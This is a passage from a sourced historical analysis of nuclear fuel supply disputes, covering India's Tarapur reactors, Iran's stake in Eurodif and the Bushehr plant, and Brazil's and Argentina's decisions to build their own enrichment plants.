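General treaty law favours India, because a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking an agreement. Under American law, however, a later statute overrides an earlier international agreement, so the executive could not ignore the 1978 act. Congress could have exempted Tarapur but chose not to. India would have faced this problem even if it had secured a perfectly drafted promise in 1963.

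The Americans also argued that India had changed the basis of the deal. John Ahearne, the commission's chairman, had voted for the 1979 shipment because he thought Prime Minister Morarji Desai had turned India away from nuclear explosives. He voted against supplying fuel in 1980 because Desai had left office and Indira Gandhi, who had become prime minister that January, would not rule out further "peaceful" nuclear experiments. Her refusal was a serious reason to reconsider the trade, but it did not show that India had broken its promises about Tarapur. Christopher described supplying the fuel as one of "our obligations".

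Glenn argued more narrowly that the agreement limited India's stock to what both parties considered necessary, so Washington could legally withhold the second year's supply. He added that the United States owed nothing to the Hyderabad fabrication plant, which did not exist when the governments signed the agreement. Christopher disagreed because the reactors could not run without the plant.

### What the shortage did to the station

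Squassoni finds that Tarapur's reactors never stopped for lack of fuel, but most of the damage came from India's efforts to conserve it. The State Department told the senators that India had run the station at about 60% of capacity since early 1977 and rationed electricity to industry in the region to make its fuel last. Running at 60% for three years loses as much electricity as shutting down completely for more than 14 months.

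The Hyderabad plant had fallen to about 20% of capacity and was running entirely on recycled scrap. The Americans had helped draw up a schedule under which uranium from the 1978 application should have left in early 1979 and uranium from the 1979 application in about January or February 1980. Late deliveries could go by air, but that cost ten times as much as shipping by sea.

The commission's staff thought the matter less urgent. They estimated in 1980 that the reactors had enough fuel for another 18 months to two years, and Gilinsky estimated that it would run out at the beginning of 1983. The State Department objected that the staff had treated the reduced output as normal. The department was arguing for the shipment, so it had reason to stress the harm. Both estimates could be correct, since a station that expects its supplier to fail can make its fuel last by generating less electricity.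 The slowdown also began a year before the NNPA became law, so uncertainty about licences was already reducing India's electricity supply without a formal ban.

### Spare parts and spent fuel

On the day it refused the fuel, the commission also refused India's applications for five licences to import replacement parts for the reactors. The act did not require full-scope safeguards for parts, but the commissioners doubted that India's other assurances would last if supply stopped. Carter's order covered the parts as well. After 1980, Kerr writes, the act cut off all American nuclear exports to India, so Tarapur would need a new source of parts as well as enriched uranium.

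The spent fuel gave India some leverage. It contained more than 1,000 kg of plutonium, which Rowen called "a kind of hostage". India said that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would no longer need American permission to reprocess the spent fuel. Indian officials had long planned to run civilian reactors on plutonium. Rao said that India had already tested its alternatives to American uranium. Washington did not want even civilian use of the plutonium, because it was urging other countries to give up reprocessing. Rowen pointed out that continued supply would only delay the loss of American controls, which expired with the agreement in 1993.

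### France, China and Russia take over

The two governments settled the immediate dispute in 1982 by agreeing that France would supply the fuel instead. According to Kerr, France did so under the terms of the American agreement with India. India got its uranium, and the United States avoided a confrontation over the safeguards and the spent fuel without issuing another licence.

French fuel deliveries must have begun after the 1982 settlement, not in 1977 as some press accounts say. In 1977 India's promise to use only American fuel was still in force, and in June 1980 the State Department testified that India had kept its obligations. In April 1981 Rao was still telling parliament about overdue American shipments and the alternatives India might use if they stopped.

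France stopped supplying fuel after it made full-scope safeguards a condition of its own exports, which Kerr dates to 1995. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had adopted the same condition in 1992. China, which did not join the group until 2004, took over as supplier. Russia, which was a member, followed in 2001, claiming an exception for exports needed for safety. Other members objected so strongly that Russia suspended supplies in 2004 and agreed to resume them only in 2006.

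Each replacement supplier relied on a gap in the export rules. France had not yet made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, China was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia interpreted an exception broadly. A fuel bank reserved for states with full-scope safeguards would also have excluded India. India kept Tarapur running for more than two decades after the American cutoff, but fewer and fewer countries were willing and able to sell it fuel.

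The 1992 rule eventually caused a wider shortage. Most of India's other reactors ran on natural uranium. India mined too little of it, and the rule cut the country off from the main foreign suppliers. Squassoni reports that some of these reactors had to run at much lower capacity. She finds it ironic that the restrictions began to hurt India at about the time the United States decided to drop them.

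### What India asked for in 2005–2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would seek full civil nuclear cooperation. India would separate its civilian and military facilities and put the civilian ones under safeguards, while keeping its weapons. Their joint statement mentioned early consideration of fuel for Tarapur. Congress let the president waive the full-scope requirement in 2006, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India in September 2008, and the new 123 agreement entered into force that December.

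The agreement contains four fuel assurances, which Kerr sets out:

- Washington would write assurances of supply into the agreement itself and submit it to Congress.
- It would join India in seeking a supply agreement with the IAEA.
- It would support a strategic reserve of fuel to guard against disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors.
- If supplies still failed, the two governments would convene friendly suppliers, such as France, Russia and the United Kingdom, to restore them.

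These assurances addressed the weak points of the 1963 agreement, which had permitted India only one supplier and limited its fuel stock. India would now have several suppliers and support for a reserve. It also insisted on a right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped. Nobody defined these publicly, but Squassoni writes that observers understood them to mean taking Indian-built reactors out of safeguards so they could use India's own uninspected uranium. India had also argued in the Tarapur dispute that its obligations depended on continued supply. Squassoni thought this a troubling precedent, even though the NPT gives its non-nuclear members no such option.

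The two governments soon disagreed over what the assurances meant. Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary, said in February 2008 that India could build a reserve to last the lifetime of its reactors. A spokesperson for the governing Congress Party suggested that reserves would keep the reactors running even if other countries stopped trading after an Indian nuclear test. But the 2006 American law said any reserve should match reasonable operating needs. It also said the United States should try to prevent other suppliers from replacing American exports if it ended them.

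Bush told Congress in September 2008 that the fuel assurances were "political commitments" and not legally binding. The State Department said they covered only disruptions that were not India's fault, and would lapse if Washington ended the agreement because of a nuclear test. The agreement does require consultations that take account of a changed security environment, which might give India an argument for testing. But Washington can stop cooperating whatever the consultations conclude, and can require the return of what it has supplied. India would therefore have no guarantee of American fuel after a nuclear test, the event most likely to provoke another cutoff.

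### The assurances since 2008

India has benefited more from the exemption of 2008 than from the American assurances. In December 2008 the French company AREVA agreed to supply 300 tonnes of uranium. India has since bought uranium from Kazakhstan, Russia and Canada, so it has several suppliers and material for a reserve. The 123 agreement did not set the size of that reserve, and India and the IAEA have announced no special supply agreement.

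American companies have yet to build another reactor in India. In 2011 Kerr attributed their reluctance to a 2010 Indian law that made reactor suppliers, as well as operators, liable for accidents. An arrangement signed in July 2010 gave India permission to reprocess American-origin fuel, which it had lacked in the Tarapur dispute. India may do so in two new plants under IAEA safeguards, but it had not yet built the plants when Kerr wrote.

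As of 2026, India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and no government has publicly cut off its fuel since the 2008 exemption. India has therefore not needed to use its "corrective measures", and the two governments have never had to settle whether India may use a strategic reserve to keep its reactors running after a test.

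## What did Iran lose in Eurodif and at Bushehr?

Iranian officials trace their distrust of foreign fuel suppliers largely to two projects of the 1970s. Iran held a 10% stake in Eurodif, the French-led enrichment company, but never received any uranium from it. At Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf, a German company began building a power station in 1975 and left it unfinished four years later. Iran's revolutionary government gave up the nuclear programme in 1979 and stopped paying for both projects, whereas India was still asking for Tarapur's fuel when American deliveries failed. Iran's better-founded complaints concern what France and Germany refused it afterwards.

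### One plant, several owners

Eurodif had a single plant, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley, governed by French law alone. The shareholders provided the capital, and each could take enriched uranium in proportion to its holding. According to *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* in Arms Control Today, only France, the host, had access to the technology. This reduced the risk that a shareholder would copy the process or divert material, but it made it hard for the foreign owners to judge decisions such as whether to invest in newer machines.

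Genton (1980), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate, counted security of supply among the benefits of building the Eurodif plant in France. He wrote that building it abroad would have exposed a crucial link in France's fuel cycle to political risk. The other shareholders took on that risk when they agreed to the French site.

Iran held its 10% of Eurodif indirectly, as a minority owner of Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran had 40% of Sofidif, and Cogema, a subsidiary of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), had the other 60%. Cogema also held 36.53% of Eurodif directly, which brought the French total to 51.53%.

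At full capacity the plant would produce 10.8 million SWU a year, of which Iran's tenth was about 1.08 million. Genton estimated that the full output could fuel about a hundred 900-megawatt reactors, so Iran's share could fuel about ten. Iran had ordered only four large reactors, two from Germany and two from France, with a combined capacity of about 4,400 megawatts. The share made sense only as part of the Shah's plan, announced in 1974, to build 23,000 megawatts of capacity.

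Iran joined Eurodif after it was founded, although some accounts, including the one in Arms Control Today, list it among the founders in 1973. Genton names the original partners as France, Belgium, Italy and Spain, with Sweden interested at first, and says Iran joined later. Iran gives the same history in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 1 March 2010 Received from the Resident Representative* (2010), a list of Iranian grievances that the agency circulated at Iran's request. Iran says there that Sweden withdrew in March 1974 and that Iran became an indirect shareholder afterwards.

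### The loan and the advance

Iran had money to lend because the price of oil had just quadrupled. *Oil for Atoms* (2022), a history of nuclear dealings in the Persian Gulf, cites a forecast that the non-communist world's bill for imported oil would rise from $45 billion in 1973 to $116 billion in 1974. France had to finance an enrichment plant that eventually cost about 15 billion francs.

France and Iran signed a broad cooperation agreement in 1974. Iran undertook under that agreement, on 23 February 1975, to lend the CEA $1 billion, with the French state guaranteeing repayment. Most accounts call this the 1974 loan. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* describes a loan of $1.18 billion, but that total includes the $180 million prepayment.

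In *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), France's Court of Cassation described an agreement, separate from the loan, that gave Iran control of 10% of the capital and a claim on the same share of the output. France could therefore repay the loan without settling what Iran could take from the plant, although writers often treat the loan as the source of Iran's right to uranium.

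Iran also held 20% of Coredif, a consortium formed in 1975 to study demand and perhaps build a second plant of the same type, according to a 1977 American report cited in Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

### Iran cancels first

In June 1979, four months after the revolution, Iran told Eurodif's board that it would not honour its commercial commitments. It also stopped meeting its obligations as a shareholder, though it made contradictory statements about whether it would keep its stake. The Court of Cassation found that Iran had stopped telling Eurodif several months earlier how much enrichment it needed, and had suspended payments it owed as a shareholder and as a customer. Arms Control Today attributes the cancellation to Ayatollah Khomeini's initial lack of interest in nuclear power.

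When Iran withdrew, Eurodif had missed no deliveries to it, and the first was not due for another year and a half. Eurodif enriched uranium that its customers supplied. Iran was to send its first natural uranium in June 1980, and Eurodif was to deliver the first enriched uranium in January 1981.

These details should be treated with some caution because they come from French institutions at a time when French companies were suing Iran. But Genton reported the withdrawal in October 1980, long before anyone was arguing about an Iranian enrichment plant. In its 2010 note to the IAEA, Iran complained at length about Eurodif without disputing or even mentioning the cancellation.

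### Twelve years of litigation

Eurodif estimated that Iran's withdrawal would cost it more than 9 billion francs between 1981 and 1990. It took the claim to arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris. To ensure it could collect any award, it also asked a Paris court to freeze the money the CEA owed Iran on the $1 billion loan. The court froze the money in October 1979.

Iran argued that a foreign state's assets were immune from seizure. In April 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal agreed and lifted the freeze, reasoning that the money would become ordinary public funds once France repaid it. The Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in March 1984, holding that a state could lose its immunity if the assets had been set aside for the commercial activity that gave rise to the claim. The Versailles Court of Appeal then found that the loan met this test, and in March 1989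 the Court of Cassation dismissed Iran's final appeals. The loan might have given Iran some leverage over its supplier, but it had become security for the supplier's claims against Iran.

Meanwhile the two governments were negotiating, and in October 1986 they agreed on a partial repayment. Pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon were holding French hostages at the time, and the Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986) noted that the deal might help to free the hostages. France paid $330 million the following month.

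The two French reactors, planned for Darkhovin near the Iraqi border, led to a separate dispute. Framatome, the French reactor builder, had barely started work in January 1979, and the order was cancelled that April. The company used the components in two reactors at Gravelines in northern France. In early 1991 arbitrators ordered Framatome to pay Iran 550 million francs, or $110 million, partly to return money Iran had advanced, as the energy newsletter MEES reported in *Arbitrators Order Framatome to Pay Iran FF550mn* (1991). That October arbitrators ordered Iran to pay Framatome and two other French companies 4.06 billion francs, or $716 million, according to MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991).

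The French and Iranian governments settled the Eurodif dispute at the end of 1991. Iran received about $1.6 billion in all for the loan and interest, and French companies were compensated for their losses, partly through an export insurer. Iran got back more dollars than it had lent, but American consumer prices had risen to about two and a half times their 1975 level, so the repayment bought less than the original $1 billion would have in 1975.

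### What survived the settlement

By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear power again, along with the uranium it had refused in 1979. In July its foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, went to Paris to complete the settlement. French newspapers reported that he asked for enriched uranium at the last moment and that France refused, which stopped the signing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, the papers observed that Iran had no working nuclear power station and no obvious civilian need for the material. France had also just announced that it would join the NPT.

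France maintained that the contract had expired in 1990, according to Arms Control Today. That date fits Eurodif's damages claim, which covered deliveries up to 1990. The World Nuclear Association attributes the refusal to political sanctions, and the newspaper Les Echos called the request a political problem at the time. France may well have had both legal and political reasons for refusing.

According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), Iran still owned 40% of Sofidif in April 2007, but under the 1991 agreements it had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium."

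| | Before the revolution | After the 1991 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 40% of Sofidif, equal to 10% of Eurodif | The same |
| Money | $1 billion lent to the CEA | About $1.6 billion repaid, including interest |
| Enriched uranium | A claim on 10% of output | No claim |
| Technology | No access | No access |

The shares had become a financial investment. Sofidif had a seat on Eurodif's supervisory board, collected dividends and passed them to its owners. From February 2007 France blocked Iran's dividends as well, because the UN Security Council had ordered states to freeze the Iranian agency's funds. The Tricastin diffusion plant closed in 2012, and Iran has no stake in its successor.

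### Did Europe renege?

In *An Unnecessary Crisis*, Zarif (2005), then Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, accused foreign suppliers of obstructing Iran's rights as a shareholder. Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, complained that Eurodif had not given Iran "even a gram" despite the shares and the loan. Outside Iran, a 2025 commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also states that the Europeans "reneged" after the revolution and that Iran waited more than a decade for compensation.

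Iran did wait for uranium, and none was delivered. But it was Iran that broke the supply agreement in 1979, while Eurodif was preparing to supply it, and the documents do not support the claim that Europe did. France refused to supply Iran in 1991, when, in its view, the contract had already expired. Iran then signed a settlement that gave it no right to uranium. Iran could not fairly claim to have kept its side of the agreement, but it could reasonably conclude that owning part of a foreign plant would not secure fuel once the host government objected.

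Iran has a stronger complaint about a smaller quantity of uranium. In the note circulated by the IAEA, Iran described a 1977 contract under which a French company would convert Iranian uranium concentrate into UF6. After the revolution, Iran wrote, the French government refused to let the company return 50 tonnes of natural uranium in this form, even though a court in Lausanne had upheld the delivery. France still held the material in 2010. The amount would meet less than a quarter of a large reactor's yearly needs, and Iran had no such reactor running for most of that time. But if Iran's account is right, the French government blocked the return of uranium that Iran already owned.

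### Bushehr's German builders

Kraftwerk Union, a Siemens subsidiary, started building two 1,293-megawatt reactors at Bushehr in 1975 and signed the contract in mid-1976. Iran paid about $3 billion. After the revolution it withheld further payments, and work stopped in early 1979, with the first reactor largely complete and the second about half built. Iraqi air strikes damaged the site between 1984 and 1988.

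Iranian officials usually don't mention that Iran missed payments. Zarif wrote that suppliers had "unilaterally abrogated" valid contracts for power plants, and Soltanieh wrote that Germany left Bushehr incomplete. According to the World Nuclear Association's chronology, Iran stopped paying before the builders abandoned the site. The new government had also cancelled the Darkhovin reactors and said that June that it was giving up the whole programme, so it seems unlikely that it was trying to save Bushehr.

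The German side had also agreed to supply fuel for Bushehr, but by Iran's account it suspended production in 1980 with about 70% of the work done. Iran says a legal ruling later ordered Siemens to hand over 110 tonnes of enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one of the reactors, along with 392 tonnes of tails. The German government would not permit the export. In July 2003 Iran sold the uranium to Urenco.

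The dates in this account are inconsistent. The note to the IAEA places the ruling in June 1982 but describes the period before the sale as almost a decade. One of these must be wrong, and the note is the only source for the ruling. The outline is still plausible, and if it is correct, Iran recovered some of the uranium's value but lost its use as fuel.

Germany did not return to finish the Bushehr plant. In August 1992 an Iranian official announced that Iran was suing Siemens for failing to complete it (MEES, *Iran Sues Siemens over Unfinished Bushehr Nuclear Plant*, 1992). When Russia later took over the project, Germany also rejected a request for technical help. By then Iran wanted the plant and was looking for a builder, so Germany's refusals are better evidence for Iran's case than the events of 1979.

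### Russia finishes the plant

Russia and Iran agreed on nuclear cooperation in August 1992 and signed a contract for the first Bushehr reactor in January 1995. Iran insisted that the Russians use the existing buildings and equipment, so they had to fit a Russian reactor into a structure designed for a German one and check tens of thousands of old parts. About 11,000 pieces seemed to work but had no manuals or specifications. Safety rules had also become stricter since 1975, so some of the German parts needed major upgrades.

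Disagreements over fuel also delayed Bushehr. Russia wanted the spent fuel back, which would keep its plutonium out of Iran. Iran wanted payment for returning it, and the two countries argued over this for two years. Russia's atomic energy ministry denied that it was also waiting for Iran to accept wider IAEA inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Confusion over Bushehr fuel supply contract*, which valued the fuel contract at about $1 billion. In early 2005 the two countries signed one agreement to supply fresh fuel and another to return it after use.

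Two years later Russia postponed the first delivery indefinitely because of a dispute over money. Iran had switched its monthly payments from dollars to euros in about September 2006, reportedly without telling the Russians (World Nuclear News, *Iran's "unprecedented attitude" leads to Bushehr delays*, 2007). The Security Council was preparing new sanctions on Iran that same month, so the dispute may have given Moscow a convenient reason to wait. The project nearly collapsed that year.

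Operators had loaded fuel at Bushehr by December 2010, but a pump supplied in the 1970s failed before start-up and may have shed metal into the cooling water. They had to remove the fuel and clean it. The reactor started on 8 May 2011 and entered commercial operation in September 2013, 38 years after construction began.

The World Nuclear Association considers that the 2005 agreements secured Iran's fuel for the foreseeable future and so removed any justification for enriching uranium at home. But they gave Bushehr only one supplier, Russia, which held back the first delivery within two years. Zarif argued in 2005 that relying on imports would leave Iran's investment in power plants hostage to suppliers' politics. An enrichment plant alone would not have ended Bushehr's dependence on Russia, though, because the reactor also needs fuel assemblies made to its design.

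A 2014 protocol extended the same terms to up to eight more reactors. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, would supply all their fuel for as long as they ran and take back the spent fuel. The two sides also agreed to work towards making some of the fuel, or parts of it, in Iran.

Rosatom has continued to supply Bushehr. The reactor resumed generation after a recent reload, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Bushehr NPP resumes electricity supply to Iran's power grid*. But war has again threatened the station. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 17 March a projectile struck a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, according to RMF24's *Rosyjska ruletka*. Rosatom evacuated staff in stages and later planned to increase its construction workforce there to 200 that November.

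## Why did Brazil and Argentina build their own enrichment plants?

In August 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Brazil that it could not guarantee fuel for the country's future reactors. Within a year Brazil had agreed to buy a complete fuel cycle from West Germany. When that deal disappointed, the Brazilian navy developed centrifuges in secret. Argentina secretly built its own enrichment plant in the same years and also blamed the loss of American fuel. Supply denial explains part of both decisions, but Brazil had been trying to acquire enrichment technology since the 1950s.

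### Brazil's early attempts

In 1953 and 1954 Admiral Álvaro Alberto, the head of Brazil's research council, bought centrifuges from scientists in Göttingen, but the United States had them seized, according to *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany*, a Wilson Center collection of archival documents with commentary. In the late 1960s two senior West Germans offered Brazil a secret centrifuge plant. Brazil declined under American pressure, according to *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor 2020), a history based on Brazilian and American records. Brazil's chief nuclear negotiator, Paulo Nogueira Batista, said Washington had threatened to block a World Bank loan for hydroelectric dams.

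The armed forces had ruled Brazil since 1964. In 1967 they decided to keep open the option of building a nuclear explosive, and they later refused to join the NPT.

In 1971 Brazil ordered its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse. Westinghouse would deliver a finished plant, and Brazil would buy the fuel from the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission. Brazil also wanted help with enrichment and reprocessing, but the United States left both out of the deal. In a secret report that April, Nogueira Batista advised working with France or West Germany on enrichment. He argued that countries with their own capacity would belong to an oligopoly, with obvious political advantages.

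### The 1974 notice

The AEC sent Brazil the notice as part of closing its order books to new contracts. The Wilson Center dates the notice to June 1974, when the agency stopped signing contracts, while Patti and Spektor date it to August, when the agency told applicants what they would get. Contracts that Brazil had signed two months earlier already allowed for such a disruption. The Brazilian government still took great offence, and nationalists called the notice a plot to stop Brazil from modernising.

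American officials promised to find the fuel somehow, but none could commit the government to doing so. When a State Department team visited that November, the Brazilians complained that Egypt and Israel had kept their contracts. The Americans replied that future supply would depend partly on how recipients meant to use the fuel. The Brazilians thought this disingenuous, with some reason, since the AEC had attributed the notice to a shortage of capacity.

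Brazil decided in 1973 to buy a second reactor and acquire the full fuel cycle. Talks with West Germany on a major agreement, including uranium enrichment, began in mid-February 1974, about four months before the AEC stopped taking new enrichment orders. Squassoni writes that Brazil "promptly" signed with West Germany after learning of the AEC's decision, but Brazil was already pursuing this policy, and the decision strengthened the case for it. The decision may also have made the policy more urgent, because Brazil imported almost all its oil and the price had just soared.

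### What West Germany agreed to sell

Brazil and West Germany signed a nuclear agreement on 27 June 1975. Brazil would buy up to eight reactors by 1990, and West Germany would help it mine and enrich uranium, make fuel and reprocess it after use. West Germany would also gain access to Brazilian uranium. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021), a study of the German side, puts the agreement's value at about 12 billion marks.

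Brazil accepted safeguards on everything it received or derived from the agreement, but not on facilities it might develop independently.

Brazil had wanted centrifuges, but West Germany gave it the jet nozzle process instead. In this process, a mixture of UF6 and a light gas flows at high speed around a tight curve, which throws the heavier molecules outwards, and a blade splits the stream. Pumping the gas takes a great deal of electricity, and nobody had run the process on a commercial scale. The West German government thought the process's inefficiency would make it very hard for Brazil to produce weapons-grade uranium, although Patti and Spektor note that South African scientists later adapted it for that purpose. West Germany also stood to learn from a large plant in Brazil whether the process could work commercially.

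Historians give several reasons for the substitution. Patti and Spektor report that West Germany had decided against exporting centrifuges by May 1974 but did not immediately tell the Brazilians. American pressure cannot explain this first decision, because the United States learned of the negotiations only that August. In March 1975 the United States asked West Germany to delay the deal until exporters could agree on common rules, and this pressure probably helped keep centrifuges out of the final agreement. Bandarra emphasises that Britain and the Netherlands, West Germany's partners in Urenco, vetoed the export of the technology they shared.

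Brazil could choose among several sellers of reactors, but none would provide a proven enrichment process. France offered reactors and Eurodif fuel but no enrichment technology. In early 1975 the American company Bechtel proposed a package that included an enrichment plant, but the State Department ruled it out.

### Why the agreement stalled

Under the agreement, Urenco would supply the enriched uranium Brazil needed until the jet nozzle process worked, but all three Urenco governments had to consent. Britain eventually agreed after Brazil accepted IAEA safeguards, but the Dutch at first insisted that Brazil join the NPT. They feared that Brazil could use plutonium from the spent fuel in a crude bomb, and that the contract might provoke American retaliation against Urenco's planned plant at Almelo.

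The three governments settled the matter in 1978. Brazil would store any separated plutonium on its own territory under West German supervision and IAEA safeguards, and would need West German consent to export it. By then Brazil had learned that a European consortium could be as difficult a supplier as the United States. But the Dutch objections did not leave any reactor without fuel, because none of the German-designed reactors was close to completion.

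President Carter, who took office in January 1977, pressed West Germany to withdraw or at least postpone the transfers. His administration feared that Brazil could copy the German equipment and use it outside safeguards. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt replied that agreements must be kept, and the deal survived. The German broadcaster DW reports that it is still in force, even though Germany has closed its own nuclear power stations.

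Brazil received very little of what it had ordered under the agreement. The Wilson Center blames rising costs, technical and administrative problems in both countries, and foreign pressure. Angra 2 started up in 2000, Angra 3 is still unfinished, and West Germany and Brazil never showed that the jet nozzle could compete commercially. Even without Carter's pressure, Brazil would have had difficulty paying for eight reactors during its 1980s debt crisis.

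In February 1978 President Ernesto Geisel met his nuclear advisers to discuss the delays, the cost and the jet nozzle enrichment process. They considered both the United States and Urenco unreliable. Because the meeting was private, their distrust was evidently more than a public excuse. Geisel and his foreign minister were even willing to consider joining the NPT if Brazil had to do so to get centrifuges.

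### The navy's centrifuges

Brazil began a second nuclear programme in 1978 or 1979, outside international safeguards. Participants usually call it the "autonomous" programme, while critics prefer "parallel". According to the Wilson Center, it aimed to develop a Brazilian enrichment process, a nuclear-powered submarine and nuclear explosives.

Brazil's armed services each took a different route, and only the navy's project succeeded. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the navy worked on centrifuges with IPEN, a nuclear research institute in São Paulo, while the army favoured graphite reactors suited to making plutonium. The air force studied laser enrichment and reportedly worked on weapons design and a test site.

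According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, Othon Pinheiro da Silva and his team at IPEN built their first centrifuge in 1981 and had nine by 1984. José Sarney, the first civilian president after the dictatorship, disclosed the programme in September 1987. The following year the navy opened a pilot plant at Iperó, inland from São Paulo.

Reports differ on how far Brazil's enrichment had advanced by 1987. NTI says IPEN had produced several kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2%, a level too low for most power reactors. RANE's *Brazil's First Steps Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2004) says that Sarney acknowledged laboratory enrichment to 20%. Perhaps Brazil had made uranium enriched to 1.2% and said it could reach 20%. The Carnegie Endowment says that the navy's plants could have produced uranium for weapons but that analysts do not believe they did.

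Brazil's navy wanted its own enrichment partly to fuel a submarine, a need that no ordinary supply assurance could meet. Nuclear exporters restrict their fuel to peaceful uses, so even a reliable supplier of uranium for the Angra power plant would not have fuelled a warship. The air force also reportedly had a nuclear test site, which had even less to do with electricity.

### Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu

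Argentina needed enriched uranium less than Brazil did because it had chosen power reactors that ran on natural uranium, partly to avoid depending on American enrichment. Brazil's physics society recommended the same choice in 1975, when it criticised the German deal for leaving the country dependent on imported fuel.

On 18 November 1983, three weeks before Argentina's military government left power, the head of the country's atomic energy commission, Admiral Carlos Castro Madero, announced that the commission had mastered enrichment by gaseous diffusion. Argentina had secretly begun building the plant in 1978 at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia.

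Castro Madero said the United States had forced Argentina to build its own enrichment plant by cutting off enriched uranium for its research reactors. Argentina had rejected the full-scope safeguards that the NNPA required. Argentina also wanted to export research reactors, which it could hardly do if the United States controlled their fuel.

Argentina's loss of supply is a weak explanation for a plant of this kind. Research reactors use little uranium, and Argentina found other sellers, including the Soviet Union. The NNPA's requirement took effect in 1980, about two years after work on the plant had started, although Argentina could anticipate it. The plant never enriched uranium on a commercial scale.

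Secrecy and military rule made foreign governments suspect that Argentina had a weapons programme, but the evidence for one is thinner than in Brazil's case. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in *Of Gauchos and Gringos* (2001) that Argentina never wanted the bomb. A government that didn't want weapons could still value the ability to enrich uranium as a sign of technical independence and a bargaining asset.

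### How much does supply denial explain?

Brazil was denied both fuel and the technology to make it. The AEC's 1974 notice concerned fuel for reactors that Brazil had not yet built, while most of the other refusals, from the seized centrifuges of the 1950s to the Urenco veto, concerned enrichment equipment. A perfect fuel guarantee would have resolved the 1974 complaint but not the older one about technology, because Brazil wanted to make the fuel itself.

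The refusals nevertheless affected how Brazil pursued enrichment. INB, the state company that makes Brazil's reactor fuel, traces the autonomous programme to foreign opposition to transferring enrichment technology, according to the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau. Perosa Junior, in *A política estadunidense de não proliferação nuclear e o governo Geisel*, also links the programme's origins to American pressure, which the dictatorship regarded as interference. West German centrifuges would have come with safeguards. By blocking their sale, the exporters slowed Brazil down but also encouraged it to develop centrifuges that no inspector could visit. Some officers would probably have wanted an uninspected programme anyway, for the submarine and the explosives.

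Military ambition explains much of the secret programme, but not all of it. Geisel's willingness to consider joining the NPT in exchange for centrifuges suggests that, in 1978 at least, he valued the technology more than the freedom to build explosives. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* mentions Brazil's search for independence and "grandeza", or greatness. It adds that the Brazilians saw India's 1974 test, and the limited American response, as both a threat and an opportunity.

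Rivalry over prestige fits the evidence on Brazil and Argentina better than an arms race does. RANE calls Argentina's nuclear programme the main reason for Brazil's work on weapons, but Patti and Spektor find that Brazil's leaders did not worry about alarming Argentina when they rejected the NPT. In 1980 the two military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, which would be odd if each had mainly feared that the other would build a bomb. Argentina also told Brazil about Pilcaniyeu before announcing it to the world. By then, Brazil's navy had been building centrifuges for two years.

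### How the neighbours came to inspect each other

Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's first president after military rule, wanted the two countries to inspect each other's nuclear plants. In July 1987 he took Brazil's president, José Sarney, to the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. According to Fleck's *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão nuclear, diz ex-presidente*, Sarney later said that Argentina turned out to be ten years ahead of Brazil. This seems exaggerated, since Brazil had working centrifuges and Argentina was using an older process. Sarney's government resisted mutual inspections, though he denied that the military had pressured him. That September he told Alfonsín about Brazil's own programme before disclosing it publicly, and in 1988 he showed him the plant at Iperó.

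In 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, renounced the country's secret nuclear weapons work, and Brazil and Argentina agreed on a common system of nuclear accounting. A treaty of July 1991 limited both countries to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

Each government declares its nuclear material to ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. They check the declarations by measuring material, examining records and installing seals and cameras. Under a four-party agreement signed that December and in force since 1994, the IAEA also inspects all nuclear material in both countries and reaches its own conclusions. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

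ABACC made the plants more acceptable without requiring either country to close them. Each country could inspect what the other was doing, and foreign suppliers got the full-scope safeguards they had demanded since the 1970s. Civilian governments had also helped by replacing the generals and abandoning the weapons work before the inspections began.

Disputes over access still arose with ABACC in place. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors fully view the centrifuges at Resende, a new commercial plant between Rio and São Paulo, because it wanted to protect their design. The IAEA agreed to a procedure that left part of the machines covered but let inspectors verify the uranium entering and leaving the plant.

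### What Resende supplies today

The Resende plant uses centrifuges developed by the navy and IPEN and has enriched uranium for INB since 2006. In November 2022 INB completed the plant's first phase by starting a tenth cascade, or group of linked centrifuges. Nuclear Engineering International's *INB completes first stage of uranium enrichment plant* reported that the plant could then supply 70% of Angra 1's reloads, while The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Push for Uranium Enrichment* gives only 40%. The higher figure is probably the better estimate of capacity because it comes from the plant's inauguration. The Rio Times also says that an expanded Resende would supply three reactors with 850 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, roughly ten times what they would use.

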